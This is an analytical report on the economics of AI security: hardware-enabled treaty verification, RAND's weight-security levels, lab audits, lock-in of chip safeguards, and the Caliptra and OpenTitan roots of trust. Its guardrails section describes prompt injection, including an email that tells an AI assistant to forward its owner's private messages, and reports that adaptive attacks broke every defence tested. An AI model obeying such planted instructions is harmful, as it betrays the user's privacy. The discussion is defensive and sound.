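Hardware licences are weaker evidence of the same pattern. Intel has sold processors with features that stay locked until the buyer pays. Ansari describes a proposal for similar locks on GPUs, which would fall to 1% of normal performance when a government licence expired. The basic technique is familiar, yet nobody sells a GPU that uses it to enforce government licences. Part of the explanation is technical, because such a lock would have to withstand attackers with far more to gain than a buyer avoiding Intel's fee.

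Site inspections are ready even though they have no commercial customer, because they need people rather than new chips. Proof of training still has unsolved mathematical problems, which money might not solve quickly. Commercial demand therefore seems to have the most influence on safeguards that engineers know roughly how to build but need a reason to finish.

A few cases can't establish this firmly, and the ratings are one author's reading of published work. Some of the ratings are already out of date. Ansari wrote in April 2026, citing a year-old source, that confidential computing didn't yet support jobs that run across several GPUs, but Blackwell does support them. The correction supports the demand explanation, because customers were paying for this improvement.

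### The flexHEG proposal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are an attempt to design a chip for the treaty's threat model from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second, smaller processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this "guarantee processor", which can inspect the data, encrypt it and sign statements about it.

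In a training run on 10,000 such chips, for example, each guarantee processor would count the operations its own chip performs. The processors would authenticate one another, add up their counts, and sign a statement that the run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model. A foreign inspector could check the signature without the developer having to hand over its code.

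If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors make the device erase its secrets, including the signing key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Guarantee processors could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to run large jobs without a licence, and governments could decide together how to change the rules. To keep the rules current, the processor might block the chip unless it received an update every three months or so. (A country that couldn't approve its own updates would have good reason to worry about that feature.)

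Rival states would have to trust the device, so Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the factories open to inspection. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security to take years. An early version might combine existing confidential computing features with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server. It might use locks, seals and cameras instead of a special enclosure. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor.

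The guarantee processor also can't detect how people use the results. Searching a program for security flaws looks the same whether the user plans to fix them or exploit them.

### Who would pay for it?

Petrie and colleagues hoped that demand for better security and US export rules would together get most of the parts built. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required certain foreign datacenters to protect advanced models even from employees with physical access. The government withdrew the rule that May, a month after the date on the flexHEG paper.

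Commercial demand has held up better. In June 2026 NVIDIA announced that Apple was using its confidential GPUs in Google's cloud to run AI features for Apple's customers. Apple promises them that nobody can read their requests, so it has a reputation to protect, and it has enough buying power to ask for more than the standard product. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak users' data, Apple relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a failure by one vendor shouldn't expose the data. Anthropic has also published design principles for running AI models with confidential computing.

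These companies pay for encryption and attestation, the parts of a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) that already exist. None of them needs a signed count of a chip's operations to give a foreign government.

Labs might buy the tamper-resistant enclosure too. If a lab placed a model worth $1 billion at 100 customers' sites, and each site had a one in a thousand chance per year that someone would steal the model by attacking the hardware, the lab's expected loss would be $100 million a year. It could sensibly pay up to $1 million per site each year for enclosures that prevented this. But most labs would probably keep their best models in the cloud until enclosures were cheap. Labs that did buy enclosures would have no reason to pay for an open design or to let foreign governments inspect the factory.

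Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more optimistic about chipmakers' incentives. If chipmakers built tamper-resistant reporting into their chips, governments could allow sales they now forbid, which would give the chipmakers new markets. A common international standard would also cost them less than separate rules in each country. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, make a similar argument about exports, but caution that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing controls. Baker and colleagues also think verification could bring American companies more revenue than broad export bans do.

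NVIDIA's new requirement for foreign neoclouds gives this argument some support, since it shows that a chipmaker will impose checks on its customers when its access to markets is in danger. But location software is much cheaper than a new chip, and chipmakers have found other ways into restricted markets. In August 2025 the US government let NVIDIA and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Gomes cites this arrangement as a sign that commercial deals can serve as tools of governance, but it could equally show that a company can buy access without building anything. The H200 sales to China that began to win approval in January 2026 can't have depended on tamper-resistant workload reports either, since no chip produces them.

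Buyers might also refuse the chips. Gomes counts it as an advantage that the built-in constraints would apply even to hostile users, but a hostile user would see them as a reason to buy something else. China has already challenged NVIDIA over alleged location tracking, and a chip that reported its workload to a foreign authority would presumably be even less welcome there, so a chipmaker could get US permission to sell to China and still find no buyer. The market-access argument is more convincing for countries such as Malaysia, which depend on American chips and have fewer alternatives. Gomes accepts that persuading chipmakers to adopt the technology is harder than building it.

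O'Gara and colleagues suggest another commercial motive for workload checks. Some customers breach NVIDIA's terms of service by training AI models on large numbers of its cheaper gaming GPUs, and the checks could help NVIDIA stop them and sell more datacenter chips. This motive is believable, but NVIDIA would want checks that distinguish games from AI on cheap chips, not the measurements of the largest training runs on expensive chips that a treaty would need.

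Nobody currently buys treaty verification, because no treaty requires it. Suppose a vendor would have to spend $300 million to develop a suitable chip, with a 5% chance that governments will create a market for it. The vendor would need $6 billion in profit from that market to break even on average. If the design were open source, competitors could copy it and drive the price down. Both sides of a treaty would also have to accept the vendor, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features in the chips.

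Waiting for a buyer could take too long. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, followed by four more years for enough of the new chips to reach datacenters. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would be in place between mid-2032 and early 2035. Governments can insist on special features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks this leverage could fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one.

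Public and charitable money could fill part of the gap. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the flexHEG study. Baker and colleagues suggest that philanthropists, government AI safety institutes and the US military research agency DARPA could fund the technical work. The public programme proposed by the Institute for Progress would pay for early research but probably not for a finished AI chip. Lucid's attestation service, by contrast, is closer to what customers already want.

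Governments might decide they can do without the new hardware. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are ready now, and recording devices could be attached to existing chips without waiting for NVIDIA to redesign them. Those are good reasons to start with these cheaper methods, but doing so would shrink the future market for flexHEGs and give chipmakers even less reason to invest in them before a treaty exists.

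## How audit standards limit datacenter security

Confidential computing can hide a model's weights from the people who run a datacenter, but a thief has many other ways to get them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists 38, from stolen passwords and bribed staff to an armed break-in. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

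AI labs can't prepare equally well for every attacker. Auditors and customers influence which attackers labs prioritize, because a company has more reason to buy protection that an auditor or customer will ask about. Auditors often have no written test for defenses against the most capable attackers.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff at leading AI labs, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

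| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | The weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
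| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The SL4 control limits how fast data can leave the hardware, which works because the weights are a very large file. At 1 megabyte a second, copying a 2-terabyte model takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same limit would let through more than 150 answers of 1,000 words every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would hardly affect normal use, but others expected them to be ineffective and to cause severe problems for legitimate users.

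The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a one in five chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 4% with two layers, 0.16% with four and about one in 400,000 with eight. Real layers are rarely that independent. If there is a 1% chance that the attacker can recruit an administrator who controls every layer, the overall risk is at least 1% however many layers the lab adds.

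The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An audit for SL5 would be hard to write while experts disagree that much about what it requires.

### What a certificate says about the level

RAND's security levels (SLs) include several US government standards. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, which covers sensitive government information on contractors' computers, and eventually the top grade of CMMC, the Defense Department's certification for contractors. SL4 includes the High grade of FedRAMP, the scheme for cloud services that federal agencies use. RAND's overview of the levels doesn't include the commercial certificates that customers usually ask for.

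| Certificate or standard | Place in RAND's levels | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | None | An accounting firm that the company hires |
| ISO 27001, for managing information security | None | A certifier that the company hires |
| PCI DSS | None | Usually an assessor that the company hires |
| NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC | One part of SL3 | At first the contractor itself, now an outside assessor for many contracts |
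| FedRAMP High | One part of SL4 | An accredited assessor, then the US government |
| Rules for top-secret intelligence | One part of SL5 | The US government |

A good SOC 2 report is probably some evidence that a lab meets RAND's lower security levels, since a careful auditor would look at logins, software updates and access rights. But RAND doesn't equate any certificate with a level, and it calls its own lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". When a lab says it has reached SL3, a customer should therefore ask who tested that and how.

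*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a later RAND study, compared the 126 measures in SL2 through SL4 with five existing sets of security requirements, including PCI DSS and NIST's main catalogue of controls. It found no explicit standard for several measures, including regular attempts by the lab's own testers to copy the weights out, decoy systems that expose intruders, the vetting of investors, and SL4's four independent layers.

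An auditor could therefore spend months at a lab working through all five lists without asking whether anyone had tested the lab's security by trying to steal the model. The gap also affects what vendors sell. Login software helps labs meet an existing requirement, but a company that offers practice thefts of model weights has to persuade each lab that the exercise is worthwhile.

Written standards don't help much if nobody independently checks compliance. The Defense Department used to let contractors vouch for their own. When it audited a sample in 2019, it found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. It later required outside assessments for many contracts. Outside assessments also have weaknesses, as the SOC 2 market shows.

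### What the labs say about themselves

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024. In a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said commercial incentives might take labs to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but were very unlikely to take them to SL5.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It added that it might not adopt these measures unless other companies did too. That May, Anthropic tightened its security because it couldn't rule out that a new model would help someone develop biological weapons. Its standard covered criminal gangs and most other attackers, but excluded the most sophisticated insiders and state operations.

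These statements are hard to compare. Mitch and colleagues found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on six documents between them, including SOC 2, RAND's levels and NSA guidance. The statements are also mostly targets the companies set for themselves, so they don't establish what level any lab has reached as of December 2026.

### Why SL5 has few buyers

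In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, such as tamper-resistant security modules like those banks use, but large enough to run an AI model. Ladish cited RAND's estimate that the research might take five years. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate.

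The measures would also slow research. Some experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. At SL5, a lab might take longer to repair a fault in its system because nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network.

A lab that weighs these costs will mostly count its own losses from theft. Suppose a stolen model would cost the lab $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion, because the thief could use it for cyberattacks or weapons research. The lab would then base its security spending mostly on the $2 billion.

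| Step | Annual cost | Fall in the yearly chance of theft | Lab's saving | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security to SL3 | $50 million | From 40% to 10% | $600 million | $6.6 billion |
| SL3 to SL5 | $1 billion | From 10% to 2% | $160 million | $1.76 billion |

The lab would pay for SL3 without any law. It wouldn't pay for SL5, although society would gain $760 million a year if it did. These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. Moving from SL3 to SL5 is worth $1 billion to the lab only if it would lose at least $12.5 billion from a theft. Some labs' models may be worth that much now, so rising model values could partly replace regulation. But a competitor that skips SL5 can spend the extra billion on research, so even a lab that wants the protection may wait for others to adopt it first.

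If a new security device costs $200 million to develop and only five labs want it, each lab has to pay $40 million for the vendor to break even. A vendor of SOC 2 software can spread its costs over thousands of customers. Confidential computing had enough buyers because hospitals and banks wanted it too.

### RAND's options for raising the level

Mitch and colleagues studied how US regulators and industry groups enforce security in fields such as nuclear power, electricity and health care. Those schemes exist because someone concluded that market forces weren't producing enough protection. For AI, the study describes four options:

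- Congress could make security standards compulsory for labs with high-risk models.
- Federal agencies could buy AI only from authorised developers.
- Labs could form a group that certifies its members.
- The government could share intelligence and expertise with labs without imposing standards.

The first option would cover the most companies. Labs that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would need an approved security plan, and government hackers would test it. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, but the study suggests capping them at a percentage of revenue, such as 2%. With that cap, a lab that saved $500 million a year by ignoring a rule would save more than the maximum fine if its revenue were below $25 billion. A lab would probably worry more about the power to halt its training or sales.

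Even this option aims for security roughly equal to SL3 and SL4. Only the study's second option, for models that handle secret and top-secret government data, would require the equivalent of SL5. The study's name for that grade, "High", could confuse buyers because today's FedRAMP High is only one part of SL4.

Mitch and colleagues couldn't tell which of the other industries' schemes worked best because they had too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. They also interviewed few current employees of AI labs. Strict rules could favour rich companies, since small defence contractors already struggle with the cost of federal security requirements.

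### Where vendors have built products

Most companies use AI models that someone else trained, and a much larger security market serves those companies. In 2026, one public catalogue listed 239 products for protecting AI systems. Its editors sort the products into 48 categories by what they protect, such as a model or its training data, and by what they do about an attack. Most products fall into several categories.

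Nearly half of the products protect the data that passes through a running AI system, such as users' prompts. More than a quarter of the categories contain no products. Only nine products help a company respond to an attack on its AI, and only two help it recover.

The catalogue counts products by what they are supposed to cover, so it can't show how well they work or how many customers they have. The near-empty categories don't prove that those safeguards are underbuilt. Responding to an attack depends more on skilled people than on software, and a company may already have general tools for restoring its systems. Recovery helps little after someone steals the weights, because the owner can't take back the copy, but it helps more when an attacker has altered a model and the owner needs to restore a clean version.

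Still, the pattern is consistent with security features being easier to sell when their results are visible. A filter can produce a daily count of the attacks it blocked, while a recovery tool has no results to report until something goes wrong.

### Do AI guardrails work?

Guardrails are filters, usually AI models themselves, that look for harmful requests and answers. Vendors sell them partly as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI will read. For example, an email might contain instructions for an AI assistant to forward its owner's private messages.

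Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that guardrails don't work and that vendors sell them with a misleading demonstration. He ran a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on AI models. In his partly speculative account of a typical sale, the vendor first runs a program that searches for prompts that make the customer's AI misbehave. The program always finds some, because every current model has this weakness. The vendor then offers a guardrail that supposedly catches 99% of attacks.

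Schulhoff's best evidence is about how vendors arrive at such figures, which is usually by testing a guardrail against a fixed list of prompts that people wrote to attack other models. When he and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic let attackers adapt to the defence, they found every defence they tested easy to break. He also argues that nobody could test every possible prompt, because the number of them has a million zeros. That argument is weaker, because we can't tell from the number of untested prompts how many of them would work.

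A vendor could reply that an imperfect filter is still useful if it reveals who is attacking. If a guardrail stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who can try 500 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. If the company closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance of success falls to about 10%. But the attacker can open another account, and a skilled attacker will succeed on far more than 1% of attempts. The vendor's reply is therefore more convincing for a bank that knows its customers than for a free chatbot.

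Schulhoff has a commercial interest too. He advises companies to hire or train an expert, and he sells courses, a certification exam, consulting and tests by human attackers. He corrected the article in February 2026, admitting that he had misdescribed a rival defence called CaMeL, which limits what an AI agent may do. His most useful advice is that companies should restrict what data an AI can reach and run its code in isolation, which they can do without buying anything from him.

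He does consider the industry's monitoring, compliance and governance tools useful. RAND also includes malicious prompt detection in SL3, but only as one of dozens of measures. Most of its experts agreed that the value of AI-specific defences was very uncertain.

### Who will audit the labs?

Government pressure is now creating a market for audits of the labs themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). On 3 December, the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines.

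Each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by 31 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no penalty for missing the date. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that minimum internal controls are due by the end of January, and a plan for technical controls on cybersecurity and biological risks is due by the end of this year.

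The companies will choose their auditors about a month before the minimum controls are due, when they can't yet know which skills the audit will need. An auditor already under contract may also influence what the audit covers. The auditor's main job is to monitor the safety of the models, and an expert in that might test whether a model gives dangerous advice without ever examining the datacenter where its weights are stored.

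Firms that already assess companies' cybersecurity are obvious candidates to be auditors. "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*) raises a good question, but Avani Desai runs one of these firms, Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services. Schellman would probably benefit from a rule that admitted only accredited auditors. Research groups that test AI models may understand the models better but have less experience with guards, networks and dishonest staff. Government hackers know how states attack, and Mitch and colleagues suggest using teams from the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. But labs may hesitate to show an intelligence agency how to get into their systems.

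With only six labs in the accord, a specialist auditor would depend heavily on each one. If all clients are equally profitable, a SOC 2 firm with 300 of them loses a third of a percent of its income when one leaves, while a firm that audited only the six labs would lose a sixth. Large accounting firms could more easily afford to lose a lab, though they may hope to sell it other services.

A thorough audit also creates a security risk. RAND lists vendors with access to a company's information as a route for attackers, and at SL3 it recommends that outside testers see the lab's designs and code. An auditor with several labs as clients would hold descriptions of each lab's weak points, so it would need strong security itself.

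Who writes the test may matter even more than who audits against it. If the labs write it, they will know what is practical but also have a reason to leave out anything expensive. There is a precedent in the US electricity industry, whose reliability group ran a voluntary scheme for years. Some companies didn't fully follow the rules, and the group eventually asked for legal powers. In 2005, Congress gave it the power to penalise companies. A later government review found that the industry's cybersecurity standards still didn't fully cover NIST's recommended practices.

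Government-written standards have a different weakness, which is that agencies can be slow to update them. The Department of Homeland Security went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found it no longer relevant. An AI standard could become outdated much faster. Mitch and colleagues favour technical standards that NIST develops with the industry. They also want practical trials of controls that are too new to standardise, such as limits on how fast data can leave a datacenter.

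The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead Trump's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). They can draw on knowledge of spies and of misleading claims by companies, which would be useful in an audit standard. But under a voluntary accord, a lab can refuse a demanding test.

Illinois will have more power to insist that auditors try to steal a lab's model weights. A law the state adopted in July 2026 requires large frontier AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. By then, auditors that labs hire this December will have had a year of practice, and the labs will be used to their methods. If those methods don't include an attempt to steal the weights, Illinois may have to ask for one explicitly.

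## How an early safeguard becomes hard to replace

AI labs may keep using their first auditors' methods mainly out of habit. Safeguards in AI chips are harder to replace, because nobody can change the silicon after it is made and because other products, rules and contracts come to depend on those safeguards.

### Why the old safeguard stays

Keys fixed in silicon are the hardest part to change. Besides its secret identity key, a chip usually contains a fingerprint of its maker's public key. Each time the chip starts, fixed code uses that public key to check the firmware's signature and blocks any firmware that fails the check. The chipmaker therefore decides what firmware the chip can run for as long as the chip exists, and an update can't replace the checking code. Google has met this limit with OpenTitan, a security chip it helped to develop. The first version can check its start-up code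 with a type of signature designed to withstand quantum computers. Google needs a second generation of the chip to use another type, based on grids of points called lattices, according to its *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026).

A checking service run by the chipmaker is easier to replace. An independent operator could do what NVIDIA's service does if NVIDIA sent it the correct measurements for every firmware version and told it which certificates were no longer valid. NVIDIA already lets customers with offline machines run the checks themselves, so the technical work is probably modest. Customers would need longer to change everything they have connected to the service, such as alerts, maintenance schedules and reports to regulators. NVIDIA would also have to keep cooperating with an operator that might embarrass it.

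Licences and patents can give one company a veto over other companies' designs, as they did when manufacturers needed a licence to get HDCP or AACS keys. AI chips seem less exposed to this, since a chipmaker can presumably sign messages with its own key without anyone's permission. But an outside firm checking those messages may depend on the chipmaker's software and terms of use, and the chipmaker can change both.

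A rule that names one technique guarantees customers to whoever sells it. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, gave a similar warning in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), predicting that the Chip Security Act would make companies pay for "unproven tracking systems". Later drafts of the act are more flexible than he feared, because they accept several methods. The detailed regulations that would follow pose a greater danger, because inspectors will want evidence in one format and companies will buy whatever produces it.

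Finally, owners keep chips for years. If they replace a fifth of their chips each year, 40% of the fleet will still lack a new feature three years after it appears. Regulators must then keep accepting an older method for those chips or exclude their owners. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, calls this the most trivial kind of lock-in, because it ends when the equipment wears out. Lock-in lasts longer when the parts have to fit together. Most railways still use the early nineteenth-century gauge, the distance between the rails, though none still runs the track or wagons of that time. The gauge lasted because new wagons had to fit the old track and new track had to fit the old wagons.

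### When a switch pays for itself

A sensible owner doesn't replace a working safeguard just because a better one exists. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that a company will keep inferior equipment if running it costs less than buying and running the replacement. For a safeguard, switching is worthwhile if

B × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r > replacement + retraining + recertification

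where B is the better safeguard's extra benefit per year, n is the number of years it will be in use, and r is the discount rate, which reduces the value of benefits that arrive later.

A hypothetical company has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, all with four years of use left. A better safeguard for the AI models on these machines would prevent an extra $12 million of harm a year. The company would save $2 million of that, and its customers and the public would save the rest. Retraining staff would cost $1 million and a new certificate $3 million. The company pays all costs at the start, the benefits arrive at the end of each year, and the discount rate is 8%.

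On these assumptions, the benefit over four years is worth $39.7 million to society, of which the company gets $6.6 million. The cost depends on which part of the system has to change:

| What the company must replace | Replacement | Total with retraining and certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking software | $4 million | $8 million |
| A security module in each server, at $3,000 | $37.5 million | $41.5 million |
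| The GPUs, at $10,000 each after resale | $1 billion | $1.004 billion |

New software would bring society benefits worth about five times its cost, but the company would lose $1.4 million by installing it. Fitting the module would cost slightly more than it is worth, even to society. If the GPUs had five years left instead of four, the module's benefit to society would rise to $47.9 million, which is more than its cost. Scrapping the GPUs to replace the safeguard isn't justified for the company or for society.

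The hardware barrier disappears when the company next buys GPUs. Suppose the new ones last five years, and the better safeguard adds $50 to the price of each, or $5 million in all, but saves the company about $8 million over that time. A start-up buying the same GPUs would choose the better safeguard, since it has to train its staff and get a certificate either way. The established company would have to spend an extra $4 million on retraining and a new certificate. Its total cost of $9 million would exceed the savings, so it would order the old safeguard again, even though none of the original chips would be left.

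### The argument about typewriters

Economists disagree about how often people get stuck with inferior technology. The best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its dominance to the spread of touch typing in the late 1880s. Typists first learned the method on QWERTY machines, so offices bought those machines, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices used it. Makers of other keyboards switched to QWERTY because converting their machines cost little, while retraining was expensive for typists.

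David identified three reasons an early technology becomes hard to replace: its parts have to work together, savings grow with the number of users, and investments are hard to reverse. All three apply to AI safeguards. A chip has to work with a checking service, each extra customer lowers that service's cost per customer, and nobody can remove a key from the silicon.

David also thought that typists had ended up with the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, designed by August Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days. But *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in *Reason*, describes the Navy study, which compared 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout with 18 who had extra training on QWERTY. The Navy's report calculated the two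 groups' progress differently, which cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the experiment.

In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists practiced on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who were also getting extra training.

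QWERTY was also a good choice for the first machines, which jammed when neighbouring type bars rose in quick succession. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would have brought neighbouring bars together 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This explains the original design but doesn't make QWERTY the best layout for a computer, which has no type bars. Puffert cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, but he accepts that switching would cost more than it gained.

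Liebowitz and Margolis focus on whether a mistake is remediable, meaning that some feasible change would be worth more than it cost. They doubt that markets leave many such mistakes in place, because somebody could profit by correcting them. Brian Arthur, who developed the theory alongside David, had a model in which users settle on the technique that would be worse in the long run. As Puffert presents it, the first user of technique A gets a benefit of 10 and the first user of technique B gets only 4. B improves faster, so after 50 users its benefit would be 19, compared with 15 for A. If each user considers only the benefit available that day, everyone picks A. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that B's owner could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later.

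That remedy works only if later customers will pay for the improvement. In the fleet example, five-sixths of the benefit goes to people who aren't the vendor's customers, so a vendor that gave its product away at first might never recover the cost.

Puffert's best example of a costly lock-in, the British coal wagon, has a similar split. British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the mid-twentieth century. According to research he cites, larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and other companies owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them or pay heavy compensation. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry.

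Haste can also lock in a design too early. Puffert describes Robin Cowan's argument that governments wanted to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology quickly during the Cold War, so a submarine reactor design became the standard for power stations. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the rational choice, even though other designs might have become better with equal effort. A one-year deadline for location checks could have the same effect.

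Old technology often stays in use, but there are few well-documented cases where replacing it would clearly have been worthwhile. David himself called it an open question how much of the world works this way. The doubts about QWERTY are only partly reassuring about AI chips. A typist who learned a better keyboard would have enjoyed most of the benefit, but the owner of a GPU fleet, like the collieries, would bear the cost of a change that mainly helps someone else.

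### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Several chip and cloud companies now share designs for the root of trust, partly so that it works the same way in chips from different suppliers. One such design, Caliptra, is a block of circuits that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip, such as a processor, a GPU or a storage controller. It gives the chip an identity, measures its firmware and signs attestation reports. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project in 2022. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone may contribute to the design or use it, but those four companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. They also control the trademark.

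The Caliptra project publishes its specification, circuit design and firmware under a free licence that also covers contributors' patents. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), an article for Microsoft, reports that the project also publishes its test results. The chipmaker still supplies the memory, the fuses, the source of random numbers and any firmware specific to its chip. It can keep the rest of the chip secret, so a GPU could contain Caliptra and still have undocumented functions elsewhere.

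The chip's vendor signs Caliptra's firmware, and the chip's owner can also require its own approval. A cloud company that owns the chip could therefore refuse the vendor's update, but it couldn't run firmware the vendor hadn't signed.

OpenTitan gives the owner more control. Its first version is a separate chip made by Nuvoton, and the British non-profit lowRISC maintains the design. Customers can buy the chip or manufacture it themselves. Under co-signing, the vendor and the owner must both sign an update, so the owner has to wait for the vendor. Google says OpenTitan instead allows a transfer of ownership, after which the owner controls its own update schedule. The design is public, but a buyer still has to trust that the factory built that design and added nothing to it. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has been testing finished chips for weaknesses with Google and lowRISC,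 as it describes in *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*.

Chromebooks containing OpenTitan have been on sale since March 2026. At that time, Google expected to start using OpenTitan in its datacenters later in the year. It's unclear how many AI chips contain Caliptra. Google's documentation lists it among the components of Google's own hardware, and ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that cloud companies are increasingly building it in. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" but doesn't name any chips.

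NVIDIA and AMD compete fiercely, but both pay for a shared component, partly because large customers press them to. Based on conversations with engineers, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* concluded that Microsoft and Google would require a root of trust based on Caliptra in nearly every type of chip they buy for their datacenters. The two customers had apparently wanted different designs. If ten suppliers each developed both designs at $15 million per design, they would spend $300 million in total. Sharing one design would cost them $35 million, including $2 million for each supplier to fit it into its chips.

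The chipmakers also give up very little, because few customers choose a GPU for its root of trust, and NVIDIA can share this one and still run its own checking service. Google has a buyer's motive. In *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), it says it wants a "low-cost, commoditized" root of trust to use across its products. The circuits are also cheap. Bryankel counts about 1.6 million logic gates in Caliptra, a tiny addition to a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

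Sharing a design mostly solves the licensing problem. It also makes attestation reports more alike, which should help an independent checking service, although that service would still need each vendor's certificates and reference values. A shared design also can't add circuits to chips already in use. Caliptra 2.0 added lattice-based signatures, for example, but a chip built with version 1.0 will never have the hardware for them.

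Because the design is shared, a mistake like the one in Infineon's key-generation software could affect competing companies' chips at the same time if it got into Caliptra's fixed code. That risk seems worth taking, since public review makes it more likely that someone would find the mistake early. But if Caliptra becomes a condition of selling to the largest cloud companies, anyone with a better design would have to win over the same four companies that control Caliptra.

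### How distrust produces a second standard

China had an alternative to the TPM long before the dispute over AI chips. Its Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) does similar work using Chinese encryption methods. The TCM's current interface standard, the National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing* (2020), replaced a 2012 version in July 2021. Another component, the Trusted Platform Control Module, uses the TCM for cryptography. A TPM only responds to requests, but openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module* describes a device that also applies policies while the computer runs and connects to a management centre.

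Chinese law gave these products a protected market. *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015) explains that companies could sell or use products whose core function was encryption only if the state had certified them. The rule covered TPM chips and allowed no foreign products. China has since passed a new cryptography law, so the rule may be looser now. But manufacturers that had designed computers around the TCM, and their module suppliers, had good reasons to stay with it.

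On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking. It also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). A reader on Schneier's blog quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who was sceptical because the announcement gave so little detail.

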